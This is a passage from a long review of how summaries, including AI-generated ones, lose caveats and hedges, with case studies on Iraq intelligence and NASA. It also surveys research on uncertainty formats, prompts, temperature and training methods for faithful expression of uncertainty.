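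Without payments, people with access to AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 for unpaid participants with AI and 30 for those without it.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when they were paid and 5.3 when they were not. In each experiment with payments, the share of right answers among people with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of payments on "I don't know" answers, but found no significant evidence that it did. Payments led to a few more of these answers both with and without AI, and the large gap between the two groups remained.

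That gap cost participants money. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 4, paid participants with AI declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got the other 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents a question. Those without AI lost 0.7 cents. People with AI were too confident, but their decision to answer made sense given what they believed. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, which is high enough to make answering seem worthwhile.

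The researchers deliberately used wrong advice, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. If the advice were good, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. The researchers have not tested whether people defer as readily to an AI that is usually right. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments also compared advice with no advice rather than hedged with unhedged advice, so they don't show that a missing hedge caused the overconfidence.

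In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the hedges in a model's explanations of its answers to exam and trivia questions. In their experiments, 301 people used these explanations to estimate how likely the answers were to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

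They used AUC to measure how well the models' confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers. Those models are old, but a 2026 review of the literature on models' confidence by Yona and colleagues found similar scores for models, mostly 0.70 to 0.85.

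Steyvers and his colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer, whichever model and type of question they saw. Readers evidently respond to a hedge when it is blunt and comes first. Subtler wording may explain the weaker effects in the study of generic claims. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

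To estimate the benefit of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. With these responses, people judged the model's reliability better but answered the multiple-choice questions no more accurately. Most didn't know enough to find a better answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and on the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A hedge gives readers a reason to doubt, but it improves their decision only if they have an alternative, such as running a test or asking a specialist.

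### The missing trial

None of these experiments gave professionals the same AI summary with and without its hedges and recorded what they decided. In Lee and colleagues' test of financial summaries, language models made the decisions. Text comparisons show that summaries lose hedges, and experiments show that wording affects beliefs. The claim that a doctor or an engineer would then choose differently is mostly inference, and it is the weakest part of the argument that lost caveats endanger high-stakes decisions.

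In the closest trial with professionals, described in the review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned clinical oncology researchers to read journal abstracts with or without spin. Spin raised their ratings of the treatment's benefit by the 0.71 points mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). It also raised their interest in reading the full paper by 0.77 points, so an overstated summary may sometimes lead an expert to check the source. But the participants rated treatments and did not have to choose one. Only one other of the review's 35 reports examined how spin affects readers. It compared journal articles on antidepressants with the US drug regulator's reviews and was not a randomised trial.

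A trial to fill the gap could use radiology reports, where hedges are common and the doctor's options are clear: treat, test further or wait. An AI tool would summarise each report, and the researchers would prepare three versions of each summary. The first would be the tool's own text, with caveats missing. The second would restore the caveats. The third would add harmless details of the same length instead, to check that any effect wasn't just due to longer text.

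Each doctor would see every case once, in a version picked at random, and would choose what to do before answering any questions about confidence, because such questions may change behaviour. When Marcoccia and her colleagues asked about confidence in experiment 2, people without AI declined to answer far fewer questions than in the other experiments.

A separate panel of specialists would read the full reports beforehand and mark the caveats that should change the decision. Half of the cases would contain such a caveat. The hedged finding would be alarming in some cases and reassuring in others, so the trial could detect both unnecessary treatment and missed disease. The doctors could also open the original report, as they can at work, and the researchers would record who did.

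This would not require many people. Suppose restoring the caveats raised the share of doctors who order another test from 30% to 40%. About 356 decisions for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the decisions were independent, 89 doctors judging 12 cases each could supply the 1,068 needed for three versions.

The doctors might make the same choices from every version, perhaps because they treat any summary as provisional or rely on their own sense of how common a disease is. Missing hedges would then still be a flaw in the summary but would seldom endanger patients. If the doctors' choices changed, records of who opened the original report would help show whether a link to it is enough protection.

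## Formats that help people see uncertainty

Anyone who restores a missing caveat to a summary has to decide how to word it and where to put it. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and doctors faced this problem before language models existed, and researchers have tested several of their solutions on readers. US intelligence agencies tightened their rules after a public paper about Iraq lacked caveats found in the classified version.

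### Two public papers about Iraq

At the start of October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint and most authoritative assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later, the director of the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same programmes. Congress was due to vote on the use of force a week later (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

The main judgements in the two documents had almost the same layout and substance. But when the Senate Intelligence Committee compared them in 2004, it found that many caveats were missing.

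| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons stocks | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, with a footnote in which the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
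| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq might try one if it feared an attack that threatened the regime, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could use the agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The second row shows that a summary can keep a claim's likelihood but drop the confidence behind it. "Probably" appears in both versions, but only the secret one included the warning that there was little evidence for the claim. In the last row, the public version left out a condition. Another sentence in the public paper gained a "probably", so a program that only counted hedges would have understated how much uncertainty was lost.

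The official responsible for the paper told the committee's staff that he had asked his writers to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether any agency's name would appear on it, and without a named author "we" would refer to nobody. He thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear that the statements were assessments. But when the writers removed "we judge" and "we assess", the assessments became statements of fact. The writers could have dropped the pronoun and still expressed uncertainty. A similar paper from 1998 used "we" only once but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

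Officials had a different reason for hiding which agencies disagreed about the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. They feared that if they published the dissent, Iraq would learn which cover story sounded believable. Of the four agencies that analysed all types of intelligence, two thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme and two thought they probably weren't, but the public paper attributed the nuclear explanation to "most intelligence specialists".

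The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Outsiders could not check this until the CIA released the estimate's main findings in July 2003, after the invasion (National Security Archive, 2004). Even an exact copy of the secret estimate would have misled them, because the committee found that major judgements in it were overstated or unsupported (Kerr, 2004, *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*).

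Britain's September 2002 dossier on Iraq mostly left out warnings about the quality of the intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the secret assessments, had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy" in March. In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. These warnings were in the body of each assessment but not in its key judgements, so a summary that copied only the key judgements would have omitted them. The Butler Review thought experienced readers of the originals would have seen the warnings and allowed for them, which readers of the dossier could not do.

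In the dossier's chapter on the role of intelligence, the government acknowledged that intelligence "rarely offers a complete account" of hidden activities. It also said that it had to limit the detail it published to protect sources. The Butler Review suspected that this made readers more confident, because they may have assumed that the government had firmer evidence it was keeping secret. A caveat can therefore make readers too confident if it gives the wrong reason for missing detail.

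The dossier's most famous claim was that some Iraqi weapons were "deployable within 45 minutes". The September assessment had said only that munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. According to The Independent, the Butler Review criticised both documents for not explaining what kind of weapon the claim was believed to refer to. A summariser could not have restored that detail, because it was missing from the assessment itself.

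Apart from these points, the Butler Review found that the dossier generally reflected the assessments fairly. Nobody can know whether fuller caveats in either country would have changed a vote.

### Fixed meanings for "likely"

According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards mentioned earlier, put the law into practice in 2007. The current version gives each probability term a numerical range. The table compares this scale with the one used by the UN climate panel (IPCC).

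| US intelligence term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
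| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

ODNI doesn't allow analysts to put likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so they have to write two. For the pump, these might be "A new seal is very unlikely to leak in a cold start" and "We have low confidence in this estimate because it comes from only 40 tests." Analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty and state the assumptions behind a judgement and any significant disagreements between agencies. The public paper on Iraq would not have met the requirement to state disagreements.

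The bands are too wide for some decisions. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, so it fits both the leak rate in the full pump report and the one in the misleading summary, although the two led the engineer to opposite decisions.

Analysts may not use the scale much. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used it, and called it restrictive and cumbersome. The practitioner thought analysts were "quite unlikely" to use the scale, meaning less than 30% of the time. Neither that phrase nor that range is in the directive. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a rule can exist for years without changing how people write.

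In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, people came closest to the intended meanings of probability terms when the numbers appeared in the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probabilities the terms conveyed. Some saw the numbers in the sentence, some could consult the IPCC's table whenever they liked, and some had no guidance. Having the table available helped less than seeing the numbers in the sentence, and a later study noted that people don't always look at such tables.

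Without numbers, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to be less probable and "very unlikely" to be more probable. Suppose a city will strengthen its sea wall only if the chance of a serious flood is above 80%. "Very likely" should be enough to start work, but an official who reads it as 70% will wait.

Budescu's group found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. In an American study, people's interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but adding the numbers helped whatever their views. Putting numbers in the sentence also worked better for the terms in Directive 203.

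One problem is that the IPCC's official definitions don't match ordinary usage. When researchers derived ranges from how people used the words, one method gave 40–75% for "likely", compared with the IPCC's 66–100%. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a "likely" event might have a 99% chance, which few readers would guess. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC let authors give a narrower range than the default when the data allow it, for example "likely (65%–75%)".

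These experiments measured whether readers understood a term as intended, not whether they made better decisions. Numbers in brackets also express only likelihood, so a reader who sees "likely (66–100%)" still doesn't know whether the estimate comes from fifty good studies or two poor ones.

### A certainty rating beside each result

Medicine has a format that shows the quality of the evidence separately. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is, from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased studies, conflicting results or too little data. A summary-of-findings table then lists each outcome with its result and its rating. A simplified version for the invented pump report might look like this:

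| Outcome | Result | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New seal leaks at room temperature | 0 of 160 | Moderate |
| New seal leaks below 5 °C | 2 of 40 | Low: few tests |
| Seal leaks after more than a year of service | No data | No rating |

This layout makes several of the losses described earlier less likely to happen by accident. The temperature is part of the row's label, so a writer can't copy the row without it. The lack of evidence on old seals has its own row, whereas in prose a writer could omit the sentence about it without leaving a visible gap.

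*Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding and Rapid Retrieval* describes two trials in which researchers randomly gave people a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical studies, with or without such a table. In the first, at a workshop on evidence-based practice, people with the table were more likely to agree that results were easy to find. In the second, at a Cochrane meeting, the table helped people understand the main results and find them quickly. Both groups were already interested in medical evidence, so the table might help a busy doctor or a patient less.

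The layout of a table also affects how well readers understand the facts in it. In another randomised trial, *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1* (2016), users of systematic reviews understood a new version of the table better than the existing ones. The biggest difference was in *Two alternatives versus the standard Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation*, a trial in which Yepes-Nuñez, Morgan and colleagues compared two GRADE tables with one adapted from a US government programme. On questions about the size of a risk, or the difference between two risks, fewer than 35% of answers were right with the adapted table and more than 85% with the GRADE tables.

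GRADE's standard wording works less well for the public. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested it using a summary of a real trial of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. Adults in the United States and Norway read a summary that described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's terms, described it in plain language, or left it out. The table shows how many understood how uncertain the benefit was.

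| Description of uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that people understood whether there was enough evidence (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive. Some of the summaries gave a margin of error. Among people who saw it, 21% to 36% correctly understood how precise the result was, compared with 0% to 4% of people who didn't see it.

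Even in the groups that did best, about half of the Norwegians and nearly two-thirds of the Americans misunderstood the uncertainty about the benefit. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the American participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or answering too fast, so ordinary readers might do worse.

Few of these trials asked people to make a decision, but Holst and colleagues cite one on COVID-19 home tests that did. When quarantine was the right choice, 33% of people given the officially authorised instructions failed to choose it, compared with 14% of people whose instructions followed principles such as simple wording and clear design. The result shows that presentation can change a health decision, although the trial tested instructions rather than research summaries.

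### Dots that a reader can count

For a decision that depends on when something will happen, a picture can show the whole range of possibilities. One tested design is the quantile dotplot. To make one, a program divides a forecast into equally probable slices and draws one dot for each slice. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. This invented example shows when a bus might arrive:

| Minutes from now | Chance of arrival (each dot is 1 in 20) |
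|---|---|
| 4 | ● |
| 5 | ●● |
| 6 | ●●●●● |
| 7 | ●●●●●● |
| 8 | ●●● |
| 9 | ●● |
| 10 | ● |

Someone who reaches the stop just before minute 6 misses the bus if it comes at minute 4 or 5, which is 3 dots out of 20, or a 15% chance. A person with a job interview may want to be there before minute 5, which leaves one dot, or a 5% chance, while someone going home may accept more risk. Each can read the probability they need from the dots without telling the designer how much risk they will accept.

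The usual alternative to a dotplot is a smooth curve, where the area under part of the curve shows the probability of that range of values. People judge areas badly, and *Subtleties of discretized density plots* explains that dots give them an easier visual task. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) found that people's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dotplots than with curves, which is a fairly small improvement.

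Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. People chose when to catch a bus and were rewarded for choosing well. Some were given no information about uncertainty, some read about it in words and others saw a graphic. People who saw dotplots made better and more consistent decisions. The standard deviation in the quality of one person's decisions was about 3 percentage points with dotplots, compared with about 7 without uncertainty information. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has come by each minute, worked nearly as well.

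Both graphics did better than text, and how well text did depended on which probability it stated. This fits the threshold rule. "There is an 85% chance that the bus will come in 6 minutes or more" helps a person who will accept a 15% risk of missing it, but not one who will accept only 5%. A single hedge or percentage in a summary has the same limitation.

A good graphic can also become less useful if something else on it attracts more attention. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty display, including dotplots, with and without a mark for the average. Adding the average introduced a small bias. When a chart emphasises averages, people may look at the distance between them and overlook the uncertainty. The title on the Boeing slide caused a more serious form of this problem.

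Dotplots also require numbers. A program can draw one from thousands of past bus arrivals, but it can't draw one from a radiologist's phrase "could represent pneumonia" unless someone first turns the phrase into a probability, which the radiologist didn't give.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers sometimes leave out caveats for fear of seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether that fear is justified. In the first, people read an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some saw only the figure. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

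The table combines the four online experiments. It shows how far each format moved people's ratings compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For the range, the figure is about 56%, where 50% would mean no effect. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the source.

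It is reasonable for readers to lose some trust in a number when it is uncertain. A loss of trust in the source would be more worrying, because people could be penalized for being honest. The verbal statement did slightly reduce trust in the source, perhaps because it mentioned uncertainty without giving its size.

Adding a single cautious word had almost no effect on readers. People who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" thought the number was no more uncertain than people who read the bare figure did, and they trusted it just as much. Keeping an equally faint hedge in a summary makes the summary faithful, but may not alert readers to the uncertainty.

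Ranges had a weakness too, because people apparently couldn't tell whether a range was wide. In one experiment, halving or doubling the range's width hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, although they did notice that there was a range. For the pump, "5% (0.6% to 17%)" would probably work better with a note that the range includes the 2% at which an inspection becomes worthwhile.

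In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain than did those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In another experiment, on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall but responded to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

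The main result held up in a much larger test. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had a similarly small effect on trust in forecasts of deaths. Saying only that there was uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and the source.

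Studies disagree about how communicating uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which giving a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. In another they cite, warning people that a figure for economic output would probably be revised had no effect on trust in its source. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* reports that earlier studies frequently found no effect on trust, and describes one in which 66% of people thought a source more honest for discussing uncertainty. Some people may also think such a source less competent, so an average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. People may also respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, according to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*.

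Ratings of evidence quality have a stronger effect. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people assumed that evidence was good unless told otherwise. When people learned that its quality was low, they trusted the information less, thought the treatment less effective and were less likely to adopt it. A caveat about a weak finding should have this effect, though a hospital or company that wants people to adopt the treatment may disagree.

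### Full reports behind NASA's slides

Another way to preserve caveats is to keep a complete document behind every summary. After the Columbia accident, NASA's new safety engineering centre reviewed four projects, including the Mars rovers, and published a technical report on each. Its head, Ralph Roe, said the biggest lesson was to curb "PowerPoint engineering", according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). In the same month, NASA added *Need for Increased Use of Formal Engineering Reports* (2004) to its database of lessons. The centre had found that much of the technical data it gathered existed only as slides. The entry recommends formal reports, but adds that content should always matter more than format.

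There seems to be no evidence on whether the reports helped. Nobody appears to have compared NASA's decisions before and after the change, or with and without a full report. The practice was also uneven, as the poor slides for the 2006 Discovery flight showed. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, NASA's preparations for flying again often lacked standard processes, or any process at all.

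A full report lets a careful reader or a later investigator recover a caveat that the summary left out, but it does little for a manager who hears a three-minute summary and never opens the report. The safety centre used a more direct remedy in one of its four reviews. When a member of the team disagreed with the others about the aerodynamics of the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, the centre delayed the flight until the team had properly dealt with the objection.

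## Ways to keep uncertainty in AI output

The easiest way to keep caveats in an AI summary is to ask for them in the prompt. When researchers tested several wordings, general requests for accuracy mostly backfired. Specific requests to keep hedges helped, but many hedges still disappeared.

### Prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise the same 100 medical abstracts with three different prompts. The first asked only for a summary. The second included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had made models more accurate in an earlier study. The third told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Of the original abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did with each prompt.

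| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy raised the count for five of the six models. DeepSeek's count nearly doubled, rising by 41, which is almost certainly not due to chance. Only Claude's count fell, by seven, which could be chance. Someone who tested the prompt only on Claude might have recommended it for general use. The instruction may have failed on the other models because it leaves the model to decide what counts as inaccurate, and "the drug lowers blood pressure" does not look like an error.

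Du and colleagues gave models more specific instructions, telling them to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. With these instructions, the models included more of the findings, and the share of included findings that kept their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all findings that were included with their original level of certainty.

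| Task and model | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 42% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 39% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 33% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 16% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 22% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 24% |

A few lines of text greatly improved the handoff summaries from two of the models. The patient versions improved much less, although patients are the readers least able to notice a missing hedge.

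Du and colleagues gave all their instructions together, so we can't tell which one helped. Belem and colleagues added theirs one at a time, telling models first to keep the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally to keep the level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of outputs that distorted certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

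With the first two instructions, models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Adding the third cut the increases from 24.6% to 19.4% of paraphrases, which made increases and decreases about equally common.

Errors that balance out across many summaries can still mislead someone who reads only one. If a model changes "possible tumour" to "tumour" in one patient's letter and "tumour" to "possible tumour" in another's, both letters are wrong even though the average certainty is right. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program compare each draft with its source and reject drafts that change the certainty. They have not tested this, and the program would need to detect missing text better than current model judges do.

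### Temperature

Lowering the temperature is another quick fix, but the results of the two main studies appear to conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% would at 0. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at temperature 0 than at 1.

Both results can be right. At temperature 0, a model always uses the most probable wording, so whether this setting helps or hurts depends on whether that wording is faithful. The results also depend on how each study counts faults.

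Suppose a model summarises a trial in five sentences and, at the higher temperature, has an 85% chance of putting each one in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee count a whole summary as generalised if even one sentence is in the present tense, so this summary has a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of being counted. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the more likely wording, which here is the past tense, so the rate falls to zero. But if the same model has a 60% chance of changing "the results suggest" to "the results show" at the higher temperature, it always makes that change at temperature 0.

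These numbers are invented, and the studies also differed in model, temperature and text length. Applying both measures to the same summaries would show whether this explanation is correct.

A low temperature clearly does not ensure that summaries keep their hedges. Du and colleagues found their high rates of lost hedges with every model's temperature set to 0. Some users also cannot change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee could control it through APIs, but not in the ordinary chat windows.

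### When a hedge hides the answer

Adding hedges can also make an answer less faithful. In Zyskind's tests of literature advice, systems used vague hedges where they could have given a plain answer.

Each of the six systems responded twice to each of the 40 research questions, in separate sessions with the same papers available. The ordinary answer was a reply to a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had already studied the question. For the forced answer, the system had to choose YES or NO and give a probability. The correct choice was always NO, because all the questions were new.

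Two AI models then labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "open" or "hedged". A typical hedged answer called the question partly studied, or called it open but said earlier work had done most of it. The gap in the table is the share of forced answers that said NO minus the share of ordinary answers that plainly said the question was open.

| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap (points) |
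|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

A system that always answered NO would score 100% in the first column. But on another set that mixed studied and open questions, the forced answers were 89% to 99% accurate, so the systems could tell the two kinds apart.

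When a published paper had answered the question and the system had that paper, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers plainly said the question had been answered. Answers to open questions were hedged mainly when a similar paper existed. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. In both versions, more than 90% of the forced answers correctly called the question unstudied.

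More capable models had larger gaps. Across 22 models that worked from the same papers, the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from how the gap is measured, because a weak model that mistakes open questions for studied ones can't have a large gap. Among the 16 current models, the correlation was 0.59, with a wide margin of error.

Zyskind's remedy was to assemble the answer from parts with a template. The system's forced judgement came first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper left unanswered, drawn from the system's separate check of that paper, and then other papers as related work. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems used the same papers, the average share rose from 52% to 92%.

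Telling the models to begin with their judgement helped much less, raising the average from 52% to 63%. The opening line matched the forced judgement 91% of the time, but the text after it again made the question sound partly answered.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a template that prints every NO as a plain statement is bound to score well for plainness. The template also repeats the system's mistakes. With the shared papers, Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly judged that 18% of the questions had been studied, and its rebuilt answers repeated those errors.

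A fairer test used 60 questions, half already studied and half still open. The template raised the share of answers that plainly and correctly said which kind of question it was from 47% to 88% for GPT-6 Astra and from 68% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found worked nearly as well, with 85% for Astra and 90% for Sonnet. Asking whether the question was novel produced some of the largest gaps in the study, including one of 98 points for Astra.

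It is unclear how much the plainer answers would change what researchers do. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise whether to pursue each project. After a plain "open" answer, 23% of them recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work, compared with 84% after other answers. The rebuilt answers reduced the share making that recommendation from 70% to 39% with one pair of AI readers, but only from 52% to 49% with another pair.

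Summaries can be vague in the same way. "Cold may affect some seals" sounds careful, but its two hedges replace the pump report's count of 2 leaks in 40. The summary should give that count without a hedge and keep the "may" for the explanation about hardened rubber.

### Training

Prompts and templates try to correct a finished model, whereas training could change its habits. Most of this work concerns a model's doubt about its own answers. One method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, comes from Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. It teaches a model to hedge an answer according to how consistently it gives that answer. For a question such as who directed a certain film, the method works as follows:

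1. The model answers the question ten times, with chance affecting its choice of words.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step because nearly all their answers contained only one claim.
3. Another program checks each answer against the other nine. If six of the nine don't contradict it, the model's confidence in that answer is 6/9, or 0.67.
4. A fixed table, based on how people interpret such words, converts the number into a phrase. A confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", and one above 0.90 becomes "certain".
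5. A second language model works the phrase into the answer, as in "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film."

The researchers repeated this for 5,654 questions and trained the model on its own hedged answers, so it learned to write the phrases without the extra steps. They scored the match between wording and confidence on the scale described earlier, where 0.5 means no relation. One model, OLMo2 13B, normally scored 0.52. Asking it to express uncertainty raised this to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The share of questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

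The hedges could still confuse people. The two lowest phrases in the table are "impossible" and "almost impossible", and the trained model used one or the other in 54% of its answers. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" sounds like a denial, but the model gave Michell as its answer, with very low confidence.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that handles confidence scores and hedged wording separately. Training first rewards the model for putting an accurate confidence score beside each sentence, and gives good responses more weight when the model also correctly predicts how good its scores are. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the audience.

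On a refined version of the same scale, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 0.60 to 0.82 when the model expressed its uncertainty in words. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reached 0.66, and GPT-5, with a special prompt but no extra training, scored 0.61. Human judges also strongly preferred this method's wording, which was less repetitive.

Prompts alone have had mixed success in getting models to express uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a difficult quiz, an instruction to hedge when unsure reduced the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.34 for GPT-5 mini, but only from 0.66 to 0.63 for gpt-oss-120b.

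Eikema and colleagues tested their method only on short questions, and list summaries of many claims among the tasks still to be tried. Without changes, the method could make summaries worse. If a model drops the "may" from the pump report in all ten summaries, the summaries agree, so step 3 gives a confidence of 1 and step 4 chooses "certain". The model would then learn to write "It is certain that cold hardens the rubber."

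To preserve a source's hedges, the third step would have to compare each summary with the source document instead of with the model's other attempts. Belem and colleagues propose roughly this kind of training, using either examples of rewrites that keep the original certainty or penalties for rewrites that change it. Du and colleagues suggest using their clinical documents for such training. Neither group has tried it yet.

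### How consistently models use probability words

A summariser that adds its own "likely" or "unlikely" also has to use those words consistently. The best result came from GPT-5.4, one of nine models to which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave simulated predictions. It always picked the same phrase for the same prediction, and its phrases for likelihood were in nearly perfect order (0.96 out of 1). They differed from experts' definitions by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models, which were smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points.

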